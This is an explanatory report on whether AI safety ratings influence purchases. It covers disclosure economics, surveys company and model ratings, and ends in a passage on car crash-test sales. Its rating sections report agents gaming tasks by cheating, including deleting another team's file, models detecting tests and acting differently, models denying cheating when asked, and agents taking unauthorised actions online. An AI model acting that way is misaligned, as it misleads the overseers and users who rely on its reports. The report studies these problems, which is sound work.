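# Do Published Safety Ratings Change Which AI Systems Customers Choose?

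## What must happen before a published rating changes a purchase?

A safety rating is a published grade, score, label or ranking of how safe a product or its maker is. Governments, magazines and non-profit groups have rated cars, food, hospitals and investment funds for decades. Several organisations now rate artificial intelligence, partly in the hope that customers will prefer safer systems. If customers do, a company gains revenue by making its AI safer. Otherwise, competition may favour systems that perform well and cost little, and a company that spends time and money on safety may lose ground to one that does not.

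An AI model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of data instead of writing it line by line. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through chat apps and interfaces that other companies build into their own software. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) anyone can download and run. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Safety is broader and also covers, for example, whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful.

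A rating can make products safer in two ways: customers may choose differently because of it (a buyer response), or producers may change what they make or whom they serve (a seller response). Sellers can respond even when buyers hardly do. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of several decades of research, gives an example from Massachusetts, where water utilities had to disclose contaminant levels. The larger utilities, which had to mail the reports to their customers, cut their violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 percent. Households can rarely change their water supplier, so lost customers can hardly explain the drop.

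Safety can be profitable without any rating if accidents cost the seller enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. Competition generally pushes them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the provider may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. The result covers ordinary errors, which somebody notices and somebody pays for, but not catastrophic ones.

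A published rating is less likely to change purchases if nobody notices it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that AI is becoming what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one with the same marketing language discount both equally, so the careful one cannot charge more. A credible rating is supposed to help buyers tell the two apart.

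### The steps between a rating and a sale

For a rating to change a purchase, it has to measure the right thing and reach the buyer before the choice, in a form the buyer understands. The buyer has to learn something new from it, value the quality it measures, and have an acceptable alternative to buy.

Measurement fails more often than a published rating suggests. American public schools typically have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade, and in research that Dranove and Jin cite, the margin of error around one school's average score was as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Much of the difference between two schools' scores was therefore noise. AI tests can also fail for another reason. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could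 go undetected before release.

The timing of news affects how quickly even professional investors react to it. When companies announce their earnings late on a Friday, the immediate response of the share price is 15 percent weaker than on other weekdays and the delayed response is 70 percent stronger. The share price can catch up on Monday, but a business that notices a safety rating only after signing a year's contract is already committed.

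Buyers must understand a rating, and people seem to use the simplest number available. General Motors employees who received health plan ratings responded to the overall scores and ignored the specific ones. Older Americans choosing a Medicare plan responded to other members' satisfaction but not to more objective measures. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI. Participants worked through tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing only each system's accuracy helped participants avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But when participants saw everything relevant, they understood which systems were good and still used them too little, handing over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right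 nine times in ten.

Customers must learn something new from the rating. Dranove and Jin report that health-plan ratings had more effect in areas where people knew less beforehand, and on people choosing a plan for the first time. So a low grade for a company that everyone already distrusts should change few purchases.

Buyers must also value the quality being rated, and they can value it in different ways. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) distinguishes "quality-lovers", who keep gaining from each improvement, from "quality-satisficers", who mainly want the product to be good enough. A satisficing restaurant customer wants a kitchen clean enough not to cause food poisoning and has little use for a ranking of the cleanest. If most AI customers are satisficers about safety, a rating that separates good from excellent will change few of their choices. Some may also care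 little about harm to people other than themselves.

Finally, a buyer must have an alternative and be willing to switch to it. After ratings were published for the health plans of retired US federal employees, only 0.7 percent of the retirees changed plans because of them, according to an estimate by Jin and Sorensen that Dranove and Jin report. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 when averaged over everybody. The obstacle was inertia, and a company that has built its software around one AI model has similar reasons not to switch, since it would have to test everything again. Open-weight models give buyers more alternatives, but because they are free to download, they can draw buyers away from a highly rated product as easily as toward one.

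These losses multiply. If the measurement is sound and each of the other five steps independently succeeds for seven buyers in ten, all five succeed for about one buyer in six.

### What buyers can find out for themselves

A rating can add the most when buyers can learn little about a product on their own. Economists classify goods by how easily buyers can judge them, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer give examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Everyone knows what petrol is like. Clothes are a search good because buyers can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods to the list in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*.

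A credence attribute is a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product. Car repair is the standard case. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. (In their review of the field, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the term more narrowly, for goods where the seller knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs.)

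A customer can look up an AI product's price and learn within a week or two how well it writes and how often it refuses harmless requests. Alignment is mostly a credence attribute, meaning one that customers can't easily verify even after using the product. A year of trouble-free use is weak evidence of how a model would act in a rare situation, or when it judges that nobody is checking, and the customer may never find out that something went wrong.

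So buyers most need a rating for alignment, but they are also least able to tell when an alignment rating is wrong. If nobody sees a failure, nobody complains to the rater about it. Dranove and Jin describe how, on the early web, sites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, because the organisation gave out seals with little real checking.

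### Why good sellers do not always disclose

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued in 1981 that buyers should hardly need outside ratings, because sellers have reason to prove their products' quality themselves. Economists call this argument unravelling. Suppose four products would be worth $40, $30, $20 and $10 to a buyer who knew their quality. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, $25, so the maker of the best product gains by proving its quality. The other three are worth $20 on average, so the maker of the $30 product then gains by doing the same. That lowers the average of the remaining two to $15, and the maker of the $20 product follows. Buyers then correctly infer that the one product whose quality hasn't been proved is the worst.

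If markets worked like this, mandatory disclosure laws would be pointless and sellers would have no reason to fight them. Yet Hotz and Xiao point out that lobbying by American car dealers in 1976 led to the abolition of federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, and that in 2000 the hospitals' association opposed mandatory reporting of fatal medical errors.

The argument that sellers will voluntarily disclose their quality requires eight assumptions to hold at once, by Dranove and Jin's count. Among them are that disclosure costs nothing, that quality runs along a single scale, and that buyers assume the worst of a seller who discloses nothing. Cost alone cannot explain why some sellers withhold their quality. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations (a type of health insurer) chose to publish their quality scores, and some had gone through the measurement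 and then told the certifying body to withhold the results.

The assumption that buyers will be suspicious of silence looks especially weak. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. On average, the players who kept quiet had predicted this accurately.

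Even a seller with a high-quality product can prefer not to disclose its quality. In Hotz and Xiao's model, disclosure is free, and two firms differ in quality and in how well they suit each customer. Revealing high quality can make buyers see the two products as closer substitutes. Buyers then give more weight to price, the firms undercut each other, and both earn less than they would without disclosure.

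Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI developers have a further reason to be cautious about disclosure. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and rivals, and a risk that it has recorded but not fixed can harm it more than one it never acknowledged. A rival that discloses little avoids this harm. This is an argument, not a measured effect, and developers do publish a good deal. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025. But a plan is easier to publish than an unflattering result. AI safety also has many dimensions, so a developer can report only the tests that went well, and a buyer cannot infer much from the absence of the others.

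### How far a rating can move a market

When a rating does reach buyers, economists commonly estimate its effect with the logit model. Each product has a score, V, for its overall appeal to buyers, based on quality, price and anything else they care about. A product's market share is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the products on offer. Adding 0.1 to one product's score, with its rivals' scores unchanged, therefore adds 0.1 to the logarithm of its odds, where the odds are its share divided by the combined share of all the others.

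If a product has 20 percent of the market, its odds of being chosen are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A good rating that adds 0.1 to the log of the odds multiplies the odds by exp(0.1), or about 1.105, which raises them to about 0.2763. If every buyer sees the rating, the product's share rises to 0.2763/1.2763, or about 21.65 percent, a gain of 1.65 percentage points.

If one buyer in five sees the rating and the other four choose as before, the overall share rises from 20 percent to 20.33 percent (0.2 × 21.65 + 0.8 × 20), a gain of a third of a percentage point.

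In a market of ten million subscribers, a rise from 20 to 20.33 percent is still some 33,000 customers, perhaps enough for a sales department to notice. An experiment would need about 230,000 buyers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of significance. A small study could therefore find no buyer response even if there was one.

The same model gives willingness to pay, the most a buyer would pay for an attribute. If a price rise of $1 a month lowers a product's score by 0.05, a rating that raises the score by 0.1 is worth $2 a month to the buyer. But the developers' shares relative to one another depend only on the differences between their scores. If every leading developer gets the same grade, their scores all rise by the same amount and those relative shares don't change.

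### Two readings of the evidence

Dranove and Jin conclude that buyers respond to ratings that differ from what they already believed, provided the information is easy to find and understand. They consider the evidence fairly strong in healthcare and finance but less compelling in education. They are more doubtful about sellers, some of whom improve while others game the measure. American nursing homes seem to have gamed it when the government began to publish part of its quality data. Their quality did not improve significantly on the published measures and fell on the unpublished ones. Across 42 US states, laws that held schools accountable for test results raised scores, while publishing school report cards had no effect of its own. Dranove and Jin find no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its costs.

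Winston (2008) was much harsher in *The Efficacy of Information Policy*, a review of a book that judged three of eight American disclosure policies effective. He found persuasive evidence for none of them and called government information policies "weak solutions in search of a problem". He argued that buyers already learn about quality from friends, the press and advertising, and that the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation already disciplines sellers. He also argued that studies crediting disclosure with an improvement often fail to rule out other causes. For instance, he suspected that a national fall in food poisoning explained some of the apparent success of restaurant hygiene grades.

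Winston disagrees with Dranove and Jin less than their tone suggests. He asks whether disclosure made consumers significantly better off, which is harder to show than a change in what they chose. Most of the buyer responses in Dranove and Jin's review could be real without having helped consumers that much. Winston's demand for a proper comparison is fair, and it applies to AI too, because a developer whose sales rise after a good grade may have released a better model that month.

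Winston's confidence in friends, newspapers and lawsuits applies less well to AI, because all three depend on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the product. He makes an exception for similar cases, writing that disclosure rules might work where customers struggle to connect an injury with its source and where no firm dares to advertise its safety, because raising the subject would hurt the whole industry and invite retaliation. He had fast food in mind, but an AI developer that warned customers about misaligned models would be in much the same position, because it sells models too.

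## Which AI safety ratings exist, and what do they measure?

At least eight organisations publish ratings that a customer could look up before choosing an AI system. Some grade the company behind the system, mostly by reading documents. Others test individual models and report how they behave. The difference matters to buyers because a company with good policies can still sell a model that does badly in tests.

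### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the company ratings. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the index roughly twice a year since late 2024. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the US and Britain; Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China; and Mistral from France.

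The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it has a whistleblowing policy. They used public documents, press reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each of six domains, and then averaged the domains to get an overall score.

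| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | 37 | C+ | C | C | D+ |

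Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta followed with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In July it scored 2.28 and got a C on the scorecard, although the institute still wrote C+ in the accompanying text. A single reviewer can change a score by more than that 0.03 difference. If four reviewers grade a domain and one gives a B instead of a C, the domain average rises by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. But the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI is far too wide for one reviewer to have caused.

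The Future of Life Institute's index mostly measures what companies disclose and promise. Only four of its 37 indicators are results from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models). Others cover whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for AI or answered the institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A careful but secretive company would therefore get a bad grade. Companies disclose very little about some products. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers surveyed 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and found formal safety documents for only four.

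The few benchmarks in the index may not separate companies well either. One of them, Stanford's HELM Safety, includes a test of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, that test is saturated, meaning models now do so well on it that it hardly distinguishes them.

Existential safety has by far the lowest grades. This domain covers a company's strategy for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its internal monitoring for misaligned models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy, and rated them above the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. All six domains count equally, so existential safety and information sharing each make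 up a sixth of the overall grade.

A customer who mainly worries about losing control of AI learns very little from an overall C+. The three leading companies have a D+, a D+ and a D in the relevant domain. One reviewer complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

Two other company ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, ranks companies' published plans for handling severe risks, and last updated its ranking in July 2026. The ranking covers how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds for acting on them, reduces them and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute used these indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence for its own safety-frameworks domain, though its reviewers did the scoring. Agreement between the two organisations about a company is therefore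 weaker confirmation than if they had used separate evidence.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers have published since October 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their models. A company can be entirely open about an unsafe model, so a high score shows buyers only that the company is open.

### Scores for models

The newest model ratings are easier to use when choosing a product. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on quality, speed and price, launched a safety score covering 56 models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the aim as helping users and decision-makers choose suitable models.

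The score combines five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The evaluations cover harms that nearly everyone condemns, including child abuse, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Artificial Analysis measures a model's refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests it declines, and the share of harmless questions on the same subjects that it answers. The score is a weighted mean of the two that gives more weight to the refusal rate. Without the harmless questions, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

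Very different products can have the same combined score. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers in a weighted average. A model that refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of harmless ones would score (2 × 98 + 80) / 3, or 92. A model that refuses 90 percent and answers 96 percent would also score 92. A hospital whose staff often ask about overdoses would probably prefer the second model, while the maker of a homework app might prefer the first. They would need to see the two rates separately to tell the models apart.

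Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, including any filters the developer adds. It tests open-weight models on its own computers without such filters, because a person who downloads a model can leave them out. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined wrongdoer could get from each model, but it is less useful to a business that wants to know how safe its own product will be. A business that runs an open-weight model behind good filters may offer a safer product than the published score suggests.

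*Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, known as AILuminate, also grades chat systems on how they respond to hazardous requests. Its developer, the industry consortium MLCommons, warns that the test covers only the hazards on its list, has substantial uncertainty, and uses single artificial prompts instead of sustained conversations. The last limit is serious because a chatbot that gives a good first answer may behave differently with a distressed person after several hours. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar complaint about benchmarks in general, noting that chatbots score well even as lawsuits allege that chatbots played a part in users' suicides.

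FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested attacks on four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while models from Google and xAI could be defeated cheaply. FAR.AI notes that a good result does not certify a model as secure, because the tests covered only a sample of the possible attacks.

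Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, rates how risky AI products are for children and teenagers. Parents are probably more likely than most AI customers to read safety ratings, and a rating of one product for one kind of user is easier to act on than a grade for a whole company.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the press reported on 2 December 2026. It is the only one of the eight that devotes much of its testing to agents. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

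One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and other environments. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The margins of error are wide, so the order of models with similar scores may be luck. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

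Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But Faisal also notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of which it rates. It therefore helps that Gray Swan publishes its detailed data for free, so others can look for errors.

| Rating | What it measures | Mainly for | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices, policies and disclosures | The public and policymakers | About twice a year |
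| SaferAI | Companies' published plans for managing severe risks | Policymakers and researchers | Latest update in July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much developers disclose about their models | Policymakers and researchers | At intervals since 2023 |
| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Refusal of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | People choosing a model | Live since December 2026 |
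| MLCommons, AILuminate | Responses to hazardous single prompts | Developers and business buyers | With new benchmark releases |
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | The cost of defeating a model's safeguards | The public and policymakers | As new models appear |
| Common Sense Media | Risks of AI products to young people | Parents and schools | Product by product |
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Safeguards against misuse, and how agents behave | Businesses and developers | With new model releases |

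### Where the ratings agree

Anthropic and OpenAI do well in almost every rating. They have the two highest overall grades from the Future of Life Institute, and their models were the hardest to misuse in FAR.AI's tests and had the seven best results in Gray Swan's test of cheating. xAI does badly in every rating where it appears alongside them. It failed the institute's index, its model was the easiest to misuse of the four FAR.AI tested, and a later model cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs. Since the three raters used quite different methods, a buyer can be fairly confident that xAI's safety work was behind Anthropic's in 2026.

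Google's results are more mixed. It came third in the institute's index, close behind OpenAI. Its model did poorly in FAR.AI's test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model that Gray Swan tested. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in only 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. They were also among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the AI will read.

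A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to any one of its models. Anthropic's range is narrower than Google's but still considerable, from 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 14.1 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. A customer who picked Google for its C could still get a model that cheats most of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Scores are also easy to misread because a low success rate per attempt can add up over repeated attempts. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 13 percent of the time against the first model and 44 percent against the second.

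Several of these ratings mainly concern harm to people other than the buyer. If a travel agency's chatbot refuses to help a terrorist, the agency gains little beyond avoiding a scandal. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so the public's protection depends on the weakest model available. One agency's careful choice does little to change that. But cheating and prompt injection can damage the buyer's own business, so scores for these seem the most likely to affect purchases, if any ratings of AI do.

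### Does any rating measure alignment?

None of the eight organisations publishes an overall grade for alignment. Refusal rates don't measure alignment as a whole, since a model can refuse every request for help with weapons and still lie to its user about whether it finished a task. Artificial Analysis lists deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as additions for future versions. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' alignment research and their monitoring for misaligned models, but these grades reflect companies' efforts more than whether their models are aligned.

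Gray Swan's test of cheating comes closest to measuring whether an agent does what its user intended. It records the agent's actions, such as deleting a colleague's file to complete a task, instead of asking for its opinion. The result may also matter beyond the task. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's research, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour. Gray Swan also has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17 percent (lower is better).

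Alignment includes how a system behaves when nobody is watching, which a test cannot directly observe. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and it can make the model's behaviour in tests unrepresentative. This is a worse problem than ordinary measurement error because it may not average out over more tests.

Suppose a model cheats on 20 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, its measured cheating rate is 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2 percent. If its successor cheats just as often on tasks it takes to be real but recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2 percent. A rater who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this drop from real progress.

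These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the best models get their low cheating rates this way. But OpenAI said in December 2026 that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Bengio and colleagues had reported the same trend in February.

Asking the model does not solve this problem. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation that summer, in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic and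 OpenAI have the best ratings because they did better than their rivals on certain measures, but their models can still behave in ways that few businesses would accept from an employee.

### What outside experts could establish

A rater with access to confidential information should be able to do better than one who reads only public documents, and Anthropic has given outsiders some of that access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One step in the argument is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice.

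Anthropic supports that step with its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. It says each makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

How much assurance the checks give together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30 percent of the time, and they failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). If one cause made them all fail together, all four would miss it 30 percent of the time. Evaluation awareness could be such a cause for at least some of them, since a model that recognises tests could mislead both the current assessment and those of its predecessors.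 Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October using Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

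That is a much weaker endorsement than a customer would infer from "low risk." A misaligned model too weak to cause a catastrophe is also low-risk in this sense. This finding becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same.

Confidential examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rating based only on public documents could not have taken those examples into account, and the Future of Life Institute's rating relies largely on such documents.

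Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and it drew only on the internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed. Still, if developers can block unfavourable reviews, buyers can't infer much from mild published ones.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR had far more access for this second review, including extensive non-public data and the private version of the report. The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

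## Do crash-test ratings change which cars people buy?

Safety ratings should influence sales more easily in the car market than in most others, because the tests measure physical damage, most people have heard of the ratings, and much of the benefit of a safer car goes to buyers and their families. If crash-test ratings had no effect on car sales, ratings of less familiar products would be unlikely to affect sales either.

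The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run its crash-test programme since 1979 and added a five-star scale in 1993, according to its *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over the Decades*. It adopted the stars because buyers found the earlier scores confusing. On the original scale for the frontal test, in which a car hits a fixed barrier, five stars meant at most a 10 percent chance of serious injury and one star meant at least 46 percent (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020, *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*). A rule set out in NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Safety Labeling* (2006) requires the price sticker of every new car the agency has rated to show the car's stars.

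Carmakers were at first very hostile to Euro NCAP, the European equivalent. They said its standards were too severe for any car to get four stars for occupant protection. Cars began earning four stars in July 1997, the European Commission reports, and the first five-star car followed in 2001.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that car insurers fund, runs its own tests and grades each car as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each one. It gives a Top Safety Pick award, or the higher Top Safety Pick+, to cars that meet that year's requirements. Most of the evidence on sales comes from the institute's ratings, because it tests more models than the government does.

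### What car dealers reported

In August 2012 the institute published the first results of its small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The Volvo S60 did well. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* (Cicchino, 2012), conducted for the institute, covered 206 of the 314 Volvo dealers in the US. The surveyed dealers sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18 percent more Volvos overall.

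Cicchino (2013) surveyed 275 Subaru dealers and 275 Jeep dealers for *Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales*. The Subaru Forester had just earned a top award, while the Jeep Patriot had received the lowest grade in the new small overlap test.

| Cars sold | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | 1,243 | 1,422 | +14% |
| All other Subarus | 2,727 | 2,975 | +9% |
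| Jeep Patriot | 426 | 419 | -2% |
| All other Jeeps | 1,888 | 1,906 | +1% |

In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013), the institute's president, Adrian Lund, said, "Safety sells." These surveys are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. They had no control group of dealers whose cars had received no new rating, so we can't tell what sales would have been without the announcement. The second week of the Subaru survey also included the Saturday of Memorial Day weekend, when many American dealers hold sales.

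Other Subarus sold 9 percent more that week, so the Forester did only about 5 percent better than the rest of the range. With counts this small, that gap could easily be chance. The institute suggests that a good result for one model helps the whole brand, which would make the 9 percent rise partly an effect of the rating too, but the holiday would explain it equally well. No holiday affected the Volvo figures, but a promotion or a large delivery of cars could also make one week's sales much higher than the previous week's.

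The Patriot's loss of seven sales is too small to be meaningful. The announcement reached an estimated television audience of 63.4 million, yet only 38 percent of the Jeep dealers knew about the poor grade. Only 5 percent of them had heard a customer mention the crash tests as a reason for second thoughts about a Jeep. Subaru dealers had good reason to bring up their car's result, but Jeep dealers would not have wanted to bring up the Patriot's.

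### When the award changes but the car does not

A more convincing study would compare equally safe cars with and without an award. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, made this comparison by using changes in the institute's rules. Their data cover about 5.25 million new cars that Texans registered between 2014 and 2019.

They could not simply compare cars that won awards with cars that did not, because a maker that builds a safe car may also build a comfortable and reliable one. Buyers might want the car for its comfort and ignore the award. But the institute changed the minimum grades for a Top Safety Pick almost every year:

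| Test | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, driver's side | Acceptable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | None | None | None | None | Acceptable |
| Headlights | None | None | None | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Front crash prevention | None | Basic | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

Four other tests required a good grade throughout.

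Suppose a maker sells two models that get the same results in every test, except that model A's headlights are rated marginal and model B's are rated acceptable. Both can win the award in 2017, when headlights don't count, but only B can win it in 2018, though neither car's safety has changed. Suppose also that each model sells 1,000 cars in 2017, and that in 2018 B sells 1,000 again while A sells 900. B then outsells A by 11 percent, most likely because of the award.

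Duong and Scott made this kind of comparison for all the models at once, with a regression that in simplified form is:

log(sales) = β × award + test results + model + (city, make and year)

The number β is the effect of the award. The test results account for anything buyers like about cars that do well in crashes. The model term accounts for anything about a car model that stays constant, such as its reputation. The last term accounts for whatever affected all of one maker's cars in one city in one year, such as a local advertising campaign for the brand.

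The estimated effect of an award, β, was 0.111, or about 11 percent more sales. An award would therefore raise the average model's market share from 0.60 percent to roughly 0.66 percent. A simpler regression that left out the test results gave an estimate of 0.158, which suggests that buyers would have wanted some of the winning cars even without the award.

As a check, the researchers applied other years' rules to the same test results. If the award were only a sign of a good car, those rules should have predicted sales about as well as the current ones. They predicted sales less well, although these estimates were imprecise.

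The main estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.056 and a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 25 percent. Duong and Scott found an effect of similar size for the government's five-star ratings, but their text and table are inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant. So an award probably raises sales, but 11 percent is only a rough estimate of the increase.

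Part of the increase may be due to advertising. Carmakers and dealers promote a car more when it wins an award, and Duong and Scott acknowledge that their estimate includes the effect of this promotion. That effect can be considerable. WardsAuto credits Ford's advertisements about the five-star Windstar minivan with reviving its sales. A carmaker deciding whether to build a safer car cares about the combined effect of the award and the promotion, but an award that nobody paid to advertise might increase sales far less.

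The method also compares models of the same make, so it can't show how many of the extra buyers came from rival makes. Some may have planned to buy one Honda and bought another instead.

### Few buyers look ratings up

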